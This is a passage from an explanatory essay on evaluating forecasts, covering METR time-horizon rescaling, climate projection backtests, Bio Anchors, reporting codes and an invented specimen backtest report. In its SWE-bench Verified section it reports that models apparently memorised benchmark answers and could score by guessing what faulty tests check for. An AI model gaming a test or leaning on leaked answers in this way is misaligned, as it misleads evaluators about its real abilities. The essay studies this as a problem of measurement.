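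The estimate is less secure than its interval suggests. METR's announcement lists both values for seven models, and fitting the same line to them gives a slope of about 1.26, so Costa may have used slightly different models or values. More importantly, leaving out the two versions of GPT-4 reduces that slope to about 1.03. Costa checked his result by leaving out one model at a time, which always kept at least one version of GPT-4. The evidence that the new suite stretches the scale therefore comes largely from two closely related models at the bottom of the range. However, METR's doubling time for models since 2024, which excludes both, also became shorter, and this is also evidence of stretching.

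To link two versions of a measure properly, testers need:

- **Common models.** The same models must take both versions, with the same tools and computing budget. METR also changed its testing software, and on the original tasks this alone moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78. METR found that the software explained only a small part of the overall change.
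- **A wide range of ability.** The common models should cover the range that the forecast covers. A link based on horizons of up to five hours provides little information about horizons of a month.
- **Enough models.** Costa calculates that his comparison had 80 per cent power only if the slope differed from 1 by about 25 per cent. Detecting a difference of 10 per cent would take about 31 models, and METR re-estimated only 14.
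- **Errors on both sides.** Ordinary regression treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them make the estimated slope too low, so testers should use a method that allows for uncertainty in both sets of measurements.
- **A justified scale.** For six models that took both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 using plain percentages. Using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, it was 0.98.

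Two tests can measure different abilities even when a good statistical link connects their scores. MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than MMLU, so a new training method could raise scores on one but not the other, and the old link would no longer convert scores accurately. The safest approach is to keep running the original version until every forecast about it has resolved. When that is impossible, testers should publish the score with and without the conversion. For GPT-5, the long-run trend in the earlier section gave a horizon of 85 minutes, which was 0.7 doublings too low on the original tasks and 1.3 too low on the revised ones. Starting instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revised horizon gives 102 minutes, which is 1.1 doublings too low on the revised tasks.

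Sometimes a benchmark stops measuring what forecasters cared about. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on that benchmark, which it had helped to create. Engineers had reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. Many of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent.

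Several forecasts described earlier were above that level, including the 87 per cent from Pimpale and colleagues and the survey median of 88 per cent. A model could reach such scores mainly by guessing what the faulty tests checked for or by having seen the answers. OpenAI found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Because faulty tests make scores too low and recalled answers make them too high, a forecast could match the published score and still be wrong about programming ability.

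A tester should still score such a forecast against the published number, because that is what the forecaster predicted. Judging whether the forecast was right about programming requires other evidence. The published number also depends on who runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", says that Epoch uses only 484 of the problems and made major changes to its testing software in February 2026.

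In climate science, too, the measure used for a forecast can differ from the one used to check it. Climate models report air temperature everywhere, while the usual global records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at sea. This difference makes the models' warming trends look about 7 per cent too high. Climate scientists can estimate the mismatch, and they have several global temperature records to compare. AI progress has fewer independent measures. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. He selected the sample himself, so the proportion may not hold more widely, but because those 52 results rely on one set of tasks, researchers can't detect an error common to all of them by comparing them with each other.

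### Separating the model from its assumptions

A forecast can also miss because of an assumption that its author never claimed to predict, such as the level of emissions assumed in a climate projection. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to judge a climate model separately from the emissions it assumed.

They collected 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001, and compared each with what happened between its publication and 2017, or the end of the projection if that came earlier. These were real predictions, so nobody could have tuned them to the outcome. The simple comparison was between projected and observed warming over time. The other comparison used the amount of warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap.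 For both the models and the observations, the researchers calculated

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing,

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model that assumed too many emissions but responded to them correctly will do badly on the first comparison and well on the second.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations over time, and 14 were consistent once the researchers allowed for forcing. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 per cent interval for its difference from observations included zero, which is more likely when the interval is wide. The average skill relative to a no-change forecast was 0.69 on both measures, so the adjustment did not improve every projection. No change was a reasonable reference in the early 1970s, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades.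 For projections from the 1990s, a continued warming trend would have been a harder reference to beat. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* later presented some of the projections both over time and with the allowance for forcing.

The best-known case is the middle scenario from James Hansen's 1988 study, which predicted about 54 per cent more warming than occurred. The scenario assumed that forcing would grow 27 per cent faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response to forcing was about 21 per cent too strong, a difference within the uncertainty. Wrong assumptions about emissions therefore account for somewhat more than half of the error, and the model probably accounts for the rest.

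The adjustment can also make a forecast look worse. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection had a skill of 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 after allowing for forcing. It assumed too little forcing but too strong a temperature response to it, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

Hansen's study also shows how to score scenarios. He published three, with high, middle and low emissions. At most one could come true, but each can still be tested on how much warming it projected for a given level of forcing.

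The same step works for an AI forecast that assumes a rate of growth in computing power. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the computing power used for training will triple every year, and that the time horizon will double with each tripling (the numbers here are invented). The horizon starts at 10 minutes, and two years later it is 160 minutes.

| | Growth in computing power over two years | Time horizon |
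|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 9 times | 40 minutes |
| Same rule with actual computing power | 27 times | 80 minutes |
| Outcome | 27 times | 160 minutes |

The forecast was two doublings too low. One came from underestimating the growth in computing power, and the other from the rule itself, which assumed one doubling of the horizon per tripling of computing power. The horizon actually doubled four times while computing power tripled three times, or about 1.33 doublings per tripling.

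Testers should report how the forecast did as published, because someone who planned for a horizon of 40 minutes was misled whatever the cause. They should also report how the rule did with the right inputs, which anyone who wants to reuse it needs to know. The forecaster has to publish the rule and its assumptions beforehand, because otherwise almost any miss could be blamed on an input chosen afterwards.

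Even with these precautions, the step is harder for AI than for climate. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a public estimate of training computing power and a METR horizon. For 19 of the 27 closed systems, companies had not disclosed enough to estimate computing power. Computing power also depends partly on progress, because impressive models attract money for larger ones. The adjustment can also fail when assumptions are very far from reality. Hansen's low scenario assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000, but the ocean responds slowly and would keep warming for some time, so the response per unit of forcing looked too strong. AI capabilities could similarly keep rising for a while after computing power stopped growing, as developers learned to use it better.

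One well-known AI forecast has already been partly checked in this way. Ajeya Cotra's central estimate in 2020 was that AI developers would have enough computing power to train AGI in the 2050s. Tom Davidson's updated version of her model moved the date to 2043. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports John Crox's analysis of where these models went wrong. Both projected that effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently it is used, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but it improved by about 200 per cent, which accounts for most of the difference. She had said at the time that she had researched the efficiency part of her model least.

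Small differences in an annual rate become large over decades. If AGI needed 10¹² times as much effective computing power as was available in 2020, reaching that level would take 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, at the assumed rate and about 12 years at the actual rate. Crox reran Davidson's full model with the newer figures and got 2030.

This corrects the inputs but doesn't test the model. Hausfather and colleagues could compare each model's response with observed temperatures, but there is no agreed date for AGI to compare with 2030. Alexander remarks that 2030 fits current expectations, which shows only that the forecasts agree. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing power AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Correcting the growth rates cannot show whether that estimate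 was right.

Some long-range targets have no clear outcome to score. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a model works for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or entirely alone. Forecasters need to choose one meaning before anyone can score their forecasts.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

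People may act on a forecast and so change the outcome. A prediction of rapid AI progress could attract investment that speeds it up. A warning about a danger could lead developers to prevent it, which would make the warning look like a false alarm.

A backtest can't detect this effect, because a forecast made today for 2020 to 2025 couldn't have influenced those years. A method could have an excellent backtest but become less accurate once governments or companies rely on it, much as a trading rule does when others copy it.

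One remedy is to seal a forecast until the outcome is known, which gives a clean test but prevents people from acting on any warning it contains. Forecasters can instead state what they expect under different responses, for example with and without a new safeguard. Only the forecast for the condition that occurs can be checked, so testers need many sets of these forecasts to judge the method.

The problem is easier to handle when the forecast is about a single model's behaviour. Suppose a simulation predicts 50 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, the developer retrains the model, and the rate after release is 10. Comparing 50 with 10 would be unfair, because the forecast was for the version before retraining. The developer should rerun the simulation on the version it releases and score that forecast. This can't be done for AI progress as a whole, because nobody can rerun the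 world without the forecast.

### High stakes and unproven skill

Some people argue that the stakes are too high to wait for proof of skill. Alexander criticises those who treat uncertainty about a forecast as a reason to assume everything will be fine, since the truth could also be worse than the forecast. The RAND report likewise recommends that governments prepare for severe cases even if they seem unlikely.

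This is a sound argument about action. Under the cost rule from the section on false alarms, a precaution is worthwhile once the probability of the harm passes a threshold. Suppose a simple reference forecast gives a disaster a probability of 2 per cent and an untested model gives it 20 per cent. A decision-maker who gives the model a weight of w and the reference forecast a weight of 1 − w gets a probability of 2 + 18w per cent.

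| Precaution worthwhile above | When to take it |
|---|---|
| 1% | Whatever the weight on the model |
| 10% | Only if the weight is above about 0.44 |
| 30% | Never, even if the model is right |

Evidence of skill changes the decision only in the middle row. Precautions that cost little compared with the loss from a disaster are often like the top row, and requiring a successful backtest before taking them would be a mistake. They are justified there because even the reference forecast exceeds the threshold, not because high stakes make the untested model more accurate.

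Expensive measures are more often like the middle row of the table, so people who propose them have a greater need for a tested forecast. High stakes can also support opposite actions. One untested scenario might imply that a country should slow its AI development, while another implies that it should hurry before a rival gets ahead. If both scenarios end in disaster, we can't choose between the actions based on the stakes alone, so it matters which scenario is more likely.

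Decision-makers also need to know whether a proposed action would work. The RAND report notes that someone who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that probability. The report therefore recommends forecasts that depend on policy choices, along with observable triggers for revising plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Acting on a trigger requires less foresight than acting on a predicted date, but the measure behind the trigger must still work when it is needed. By February 2026 METR was already describing its revised task suite as nearly saturated.

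## What should a published backtest report?

Readers cannot judge a backtest if its authors don't explain how they ran it. Forecasters in several fields have therefore written guidelines for reporting their tests, and AI forecasters can adopt many of them.

### Five existing codes

Centres that issue official seasonal climate forecasts follow rules from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Its current manual (WMO, 2023) requires each centre to make its hindcasts with the same system as its live forecasts and to compare them with the long-run average. The hindcasts should cover at least 15 years. A fuller 2007 version, WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, also required tables of hits and false alarms for points across the map, the number and dates of the hindcasts, and new results whenever a centre changed its system.

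In 2013 Lisa Goddard and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating climate predictions up to ten years ahead. Researchers using it test whether starting a model from observed conditions makes its predictions more accurate, by comparing them with predictions from the same model without those starting conditions. They also test whether the spread of the model's runs is a fair measure of uncertainty.

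Two reporting checklists come from medicine. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist for epidemic forecasts. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for models that estimate whether a patient has or will develop a condition.

Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz's *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018) gives rules for researchers who test investment strategies. Macrosynergy's *Modern backtesting with integrity* condenses them into six principles, mostly about how to do the research rather than how to report it.

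| Field | Cases and data | Reference forecast | Uncertainty | Methods tried, changes and registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal climate | At least 15 years of hindcasts from the live system | Long-run average | Error bars strongly recommended | Centres must document changes to their systems |
| Decadal climate | Results for broad regions and for single points | Same model without observed starting conditions | Check whether the spread of runs fits the errors | No rule |
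| Epidemics | Data sources, processing and lead time | Simple or established model, where possible | Present and explain it | Number of models considered, whether the test was prospective, time-stamped results |
| Clinical prediction | Dates, eligibility rules and a justified sample size | No simple reference required | Confidence intervals | Protocol and registration, or a statement that there was none |
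| Finance | Choose the sample first | None among the six principles | Be realistic about reliability | State a theory first, keep the model simple, limit the number of attempts, don't adjust it later |

A backtest can follow a reporting guideline and still be poor. A team could satisfy EPIFORGE by reporting that it considered 500 models and tested the best one on a single outbreak. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist is not meant for judging quality.

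A code can also prescribe a flawed method. The 2007 WMO rules forbid the use of future data, but they also call for centres to correct their models by leaving out a few years at a time, a method that removed almost none of the artificial skill in the El Niño study.

Under the same rules, a table with three categories of forecast and outcome generally needs at least 90 cases, but users with ten years of data can reach that number by pooling neighbouring points on the map. Sixteen neighbouring points over ten years give 160 cases, which may contain little more information than ten independent ones. The rules recommend a way of calculating error bars that allows for this, but a reader who sees only the count would be misled.

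Risbey and colleagues point out that the long-run average temperature is an easy reference to beat in a warming climate. The 2007 rules advised against using forecasts of no change as a reference for squared errors, because they are too easy to beat. The rules also suggested the mixture of the latest value and the average as an additional reference in some cases. EPIFORGE similarly recommends that if a published model already clearly beats the simple ones, authors should compare their own model with it where possible.

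### How the earthquake testing centre works

All five codes rely on authors to describe honestly what they did. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability takes many of the choices away from them. Before a test starts, the organisers and modellers agree on the region, the sizes of earthquake that count, the official catalogue that will supply the outcomes, and the statistical tests. Each team then submits either a table of forecasts or a working program. The testing centre runs the programs on new data at fixed intervals, and teams cannot change them after submitting them. A team that improves its model has to enter the new version separately, with a record that starts from zero.

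The forecasts divide the map into small cells and state how many earthquakes to expect in each. The centre first compares the total number expected with the number that happened. If a model expected 10 earthquakes and 18 happened, the chance of at least that many would be about 1.4 per cent if earthquakes struck independently. Because earthquakes cluster, the true chance is higher, and this check can wrongly count against a good model.

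To compare two models, the centre can use a version of the logarithmic score:

gain per earthquake = [Σ ln(a ÷ b) − (A − B)] ÷ n.

Here n is the number of earthquakes, a and b are the rates that the two models forecast for the cell where each earthquake struck, and A and B are the total numbers of earthquakes they forecast. Suppose both models forecast 10 earthquakes and eight happened. The first model's rate was twice the second's for six of them and half the second's for the other two. Its gain is (6 − 2) × 0.693 ÷ 8, or about 0.35, so its rates for the earthquakes were on average about 1.4 times the second model's.

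The term A − B prevents a model from gaining just by raising every rate. If the first model's rates were all double the second's, its expected total would be 20 earthquakes, and its gain would be (8 × 0.693 − 10) ÷ 8, or about −0.56.

A testing centre makes a written code enforceable. Another organisation holds the models and does the scoring, so a team cannot quietly drop a bad forecast or switch to an easier set of earthquakes. The drawback is that a model may be out of date before it has a long enough record.

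A similar centre could take a formula for predicting AI benchmark scores and run it every six months with little effort. Forecasting systems built on commercial language models would be harder to freeze, because developers change and withdraw those models. The centre could still collect these systems' forecasts at each date. It would then know when a system made each forecast, but not whether the system had stayed the same.

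### Registering a plan in advance

If there is no testing centre, forecasters can register a plan by depositing a dated copy that they cannot later alter. The plan should contain the forecasts, or the exact program that will produce them, along with the source of the outcomes, the score, the reference forecasts and the rule for leaving out cases. For an AI benchmark, the plan should also state what the forecasters will do if the benchmark's owners revise the benchmark.

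Pollett and colleagues encourage forecasters to publish their results with a time-stamped version number, so that readers can confirm a forecast was prospective. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to say if they did not register their study.

A company that wants to keep its forecasts secret until the outcome is known can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file. Changing even one character would change the code, so anyone can later check that the company has released the original file. The registry should also show how many files each group has deposited, so that no group can reveal only its best forecasts without readers noticing.

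Registration is a weaker safeguard for a backtest than for a prospective test, because a team that already knows the outcomes can register a plan it expects to succeed. But registration still prevents the team from secretly changing the score or dropping cases after seeing its results. If the plan has to change, the team should publish the results under both versions, much as Williams and colleagues did in their OpenAI study.

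### Nine items for a backtest report

The codes and the errors described in earlier sections suggest that every backtest report should include:

1. The grade of evidence. A score means less if the authors already knew the outcomes when they settled on the method.
2. The forecast origins, lead times and data versions. Later revisions can leak the outcome, and results from different periods may not be comparable. ECMWF's *Verification methodology*, from the European weather centre, warns that forecasting centres use different hindcast periods and numbers of runs, which affects estimates of their quality.
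3. How the authors chose the cases, and how many they left out. They may have removed the cases on which the method would have failed.
4. Several reference forecasts, including the best simple one available at the origin. Suckling and Thompson (2014), in *Evaluating model performance*, warn climate modellers against choosing the performance measure that shows their results in the best light, and a weak reference can flatter a method in the same way.
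5. All hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives for yes-or-no forecasts. Readers can then apply their own costs.
6. The uncertainty of the result and the effective sample size. A large number of related cases can make a chance result look certain.
7. The number of methods tried, with the scores of those the authors rejected. Readers need these to judge how much the search inflated the best score.
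8. Changes after registration, and changes to the forecasting system during the test. *Forecast Verification*, a handbook, points out that modellers keep revising their systems, so an average over past years may not describe the current version.
9. Failures, including cases where the method gave no forecast. Suckling and Thompson recommend looking at when a model fails as well as how often, because knowledge of the subject may then explain why.

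### A specimen report

Suppose a team has a formula that predicts large gains on AI benchmarks from past gains and the computing power of announced models (all numbers here are invented). For each of 20 benchmarks, the formula gives the probability that the best score will close at least a fifth of its gap to 100 per cent within six months, for example by rising from 60 to 68. The team runs it from six forecast origins and counts any probability of 50 per cent or more as an alarm. The reference in the last column is a probability calculated from each benchmark's own past trend.

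| Forecast origin | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | Brier score, formula | Brier score, trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| December 2022 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| June 2023 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| December 2023 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| June 2024 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| December 2024 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
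| All | 24 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0.180 | 0.193 |

The team's report could then read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grade of evidence | Backtest. The team knew the outcomes when it designed the formula. |
| Origins and data | Six origins at the end of June and December, 2022 to 2024, with a lead time of six months. The team used saved copies of the scores from each origin, except for 9 of the 120 forecasts, where only the current web page was available. |
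| Choice of cases | All 22 benchmarks with at least four published scores by June 2022, except two whose owners had deleted the old scores. |
| Reference forecasts (Brier scores) | Always 0 per cent: 0.333. Base rate before June 2022, 25 per cent: 0.229. Continued trend: 0.193. Formula: 0.180. |
| Hits and false alarms | 24 hits, 16 misses, 16 false alarms, 64 correct negatives. Hit rate 60 per cent, false alarm ratio 40 per cent, false alarm rate 20 per cent. |
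| Uncertainty | Advantage over the base rate: 0.049 (95 per cent interval 0.030 to 0.068). Advantage over the trend: 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.041). Effective sample size for the comparison with the trend: about 30. |
| Methods tried | 12 versions of the formula, with Brier scores from 0.180 to 0.214 and a median of 0.195. |
| Changes after registration | The team registered all 12 versions on 2 March 2026, before scoring any of them. It later lowered the alarm threshold from 60 to 50 per cent. At 60 per cent there were 18 hits, 22 misses, 9 false alarms and 71 correct negatives. |
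| Failures | From the June 2024 origin, the formula missed 8 of 12 large gains and scored worse than the trend. It gave a forecast in every case. |

The entry on uncertainty changes the conclusion. The formula's advantage over the trend had a standard deviation of 0.06 across forecasts. If all 120 forecasts were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the average advantage would run from 0.003 to 0.024, and the formula would seem better than the trend. But one new AI model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so forecasts from the same origin tend to succeed or fail together.

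The team therefore treated each origin as one case. The six advantages were 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, −0.04 and 0.02. Their average has a standard error of 0.011, which with only six cases gives an interval from −0.015 to 0.041. This interval does not account for the search among 12 versions. The median version did slightly worse than the trend, which is another reason to doubt that the formula adds much to the trend.

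A press release could overstate the result without giving a single wrong figure:

> "Our formula predicts leaps in AI with 73 per cent accuracy and cuts forecasting error by 46 per cent."

The formula was right in 88 of 120 cases, but someone who never predicted a large gain would have been right in 80, or 67 per cent. The 46 per cent is the formula's skill relative to always giving a large gain a probability of zero, the weakest of the three references. A correct sentence would be:

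> "In a backtest over six half-year periods, the best of 12 formulas predicted large benchmark gains better than the base rate but not demonstrably better than a continued trend, and it missed most of the gains in late 2024."

### What the items cost and how to check them

Most of the nine items take little work to report because the team already has the information. For example, it needs the origins, the outcomes and the number of false alarms to calculate a score. A log of the methods tried is also easy to keep from the start, but nobody can reliably reconstruct one a year later. Old data versions can be impossible to recover, and estimating the effective sample size takes some statistical skill.

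When data are private, it is hard for outsiders to verify how the cases were chosen and which versions of the data were used. A company that predicts how often its chatbot will misbehave can publish the predicted and actual counts for each kind of misbehaviour without exposing any user. It usually can't publish the conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether the sample was random or the grading was accurate. EPIFORGE recommends that authors who withhold data or code explain why, which is a sensible minimum but doesn't let readers check the result.

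If the team in the specimen published a file with its 120 forecasts and their outcomes, anyone could recalculate the formula's scores. Shared software makes this easier and makes mistakes less likely. Under the 2007 WMO rules, designated centres provided scoring programs and drew the graphs for all participants.

Even official checks can leave out verification scores. In one review, a WMO expert team found that all the forecasting centres complied with the rules on hindcast length and on matching their hindcasts to their live systems, but it postponed the verification check because the arrangements for verification were changing.

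If the data is private, a company could let an independent auditor run the published scoring program on the company's computers. The auditor could also draw a random sample of cases, grade them again without seeing the original grades, and compare the registered plan with the files the company used. Publishing the auditor's findings would give outsiders some assurance without releasing the data.

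The number of methods tried is the hardest item to check. An auditor can count runs in the company's computing logs, but will miss deleted runs and methods a researcher tried on a personal laptop. When the count is in doubt, the auditor can avoid relying on it by asking the company for one final method and scoring that method on outcomes that have not happened yet.
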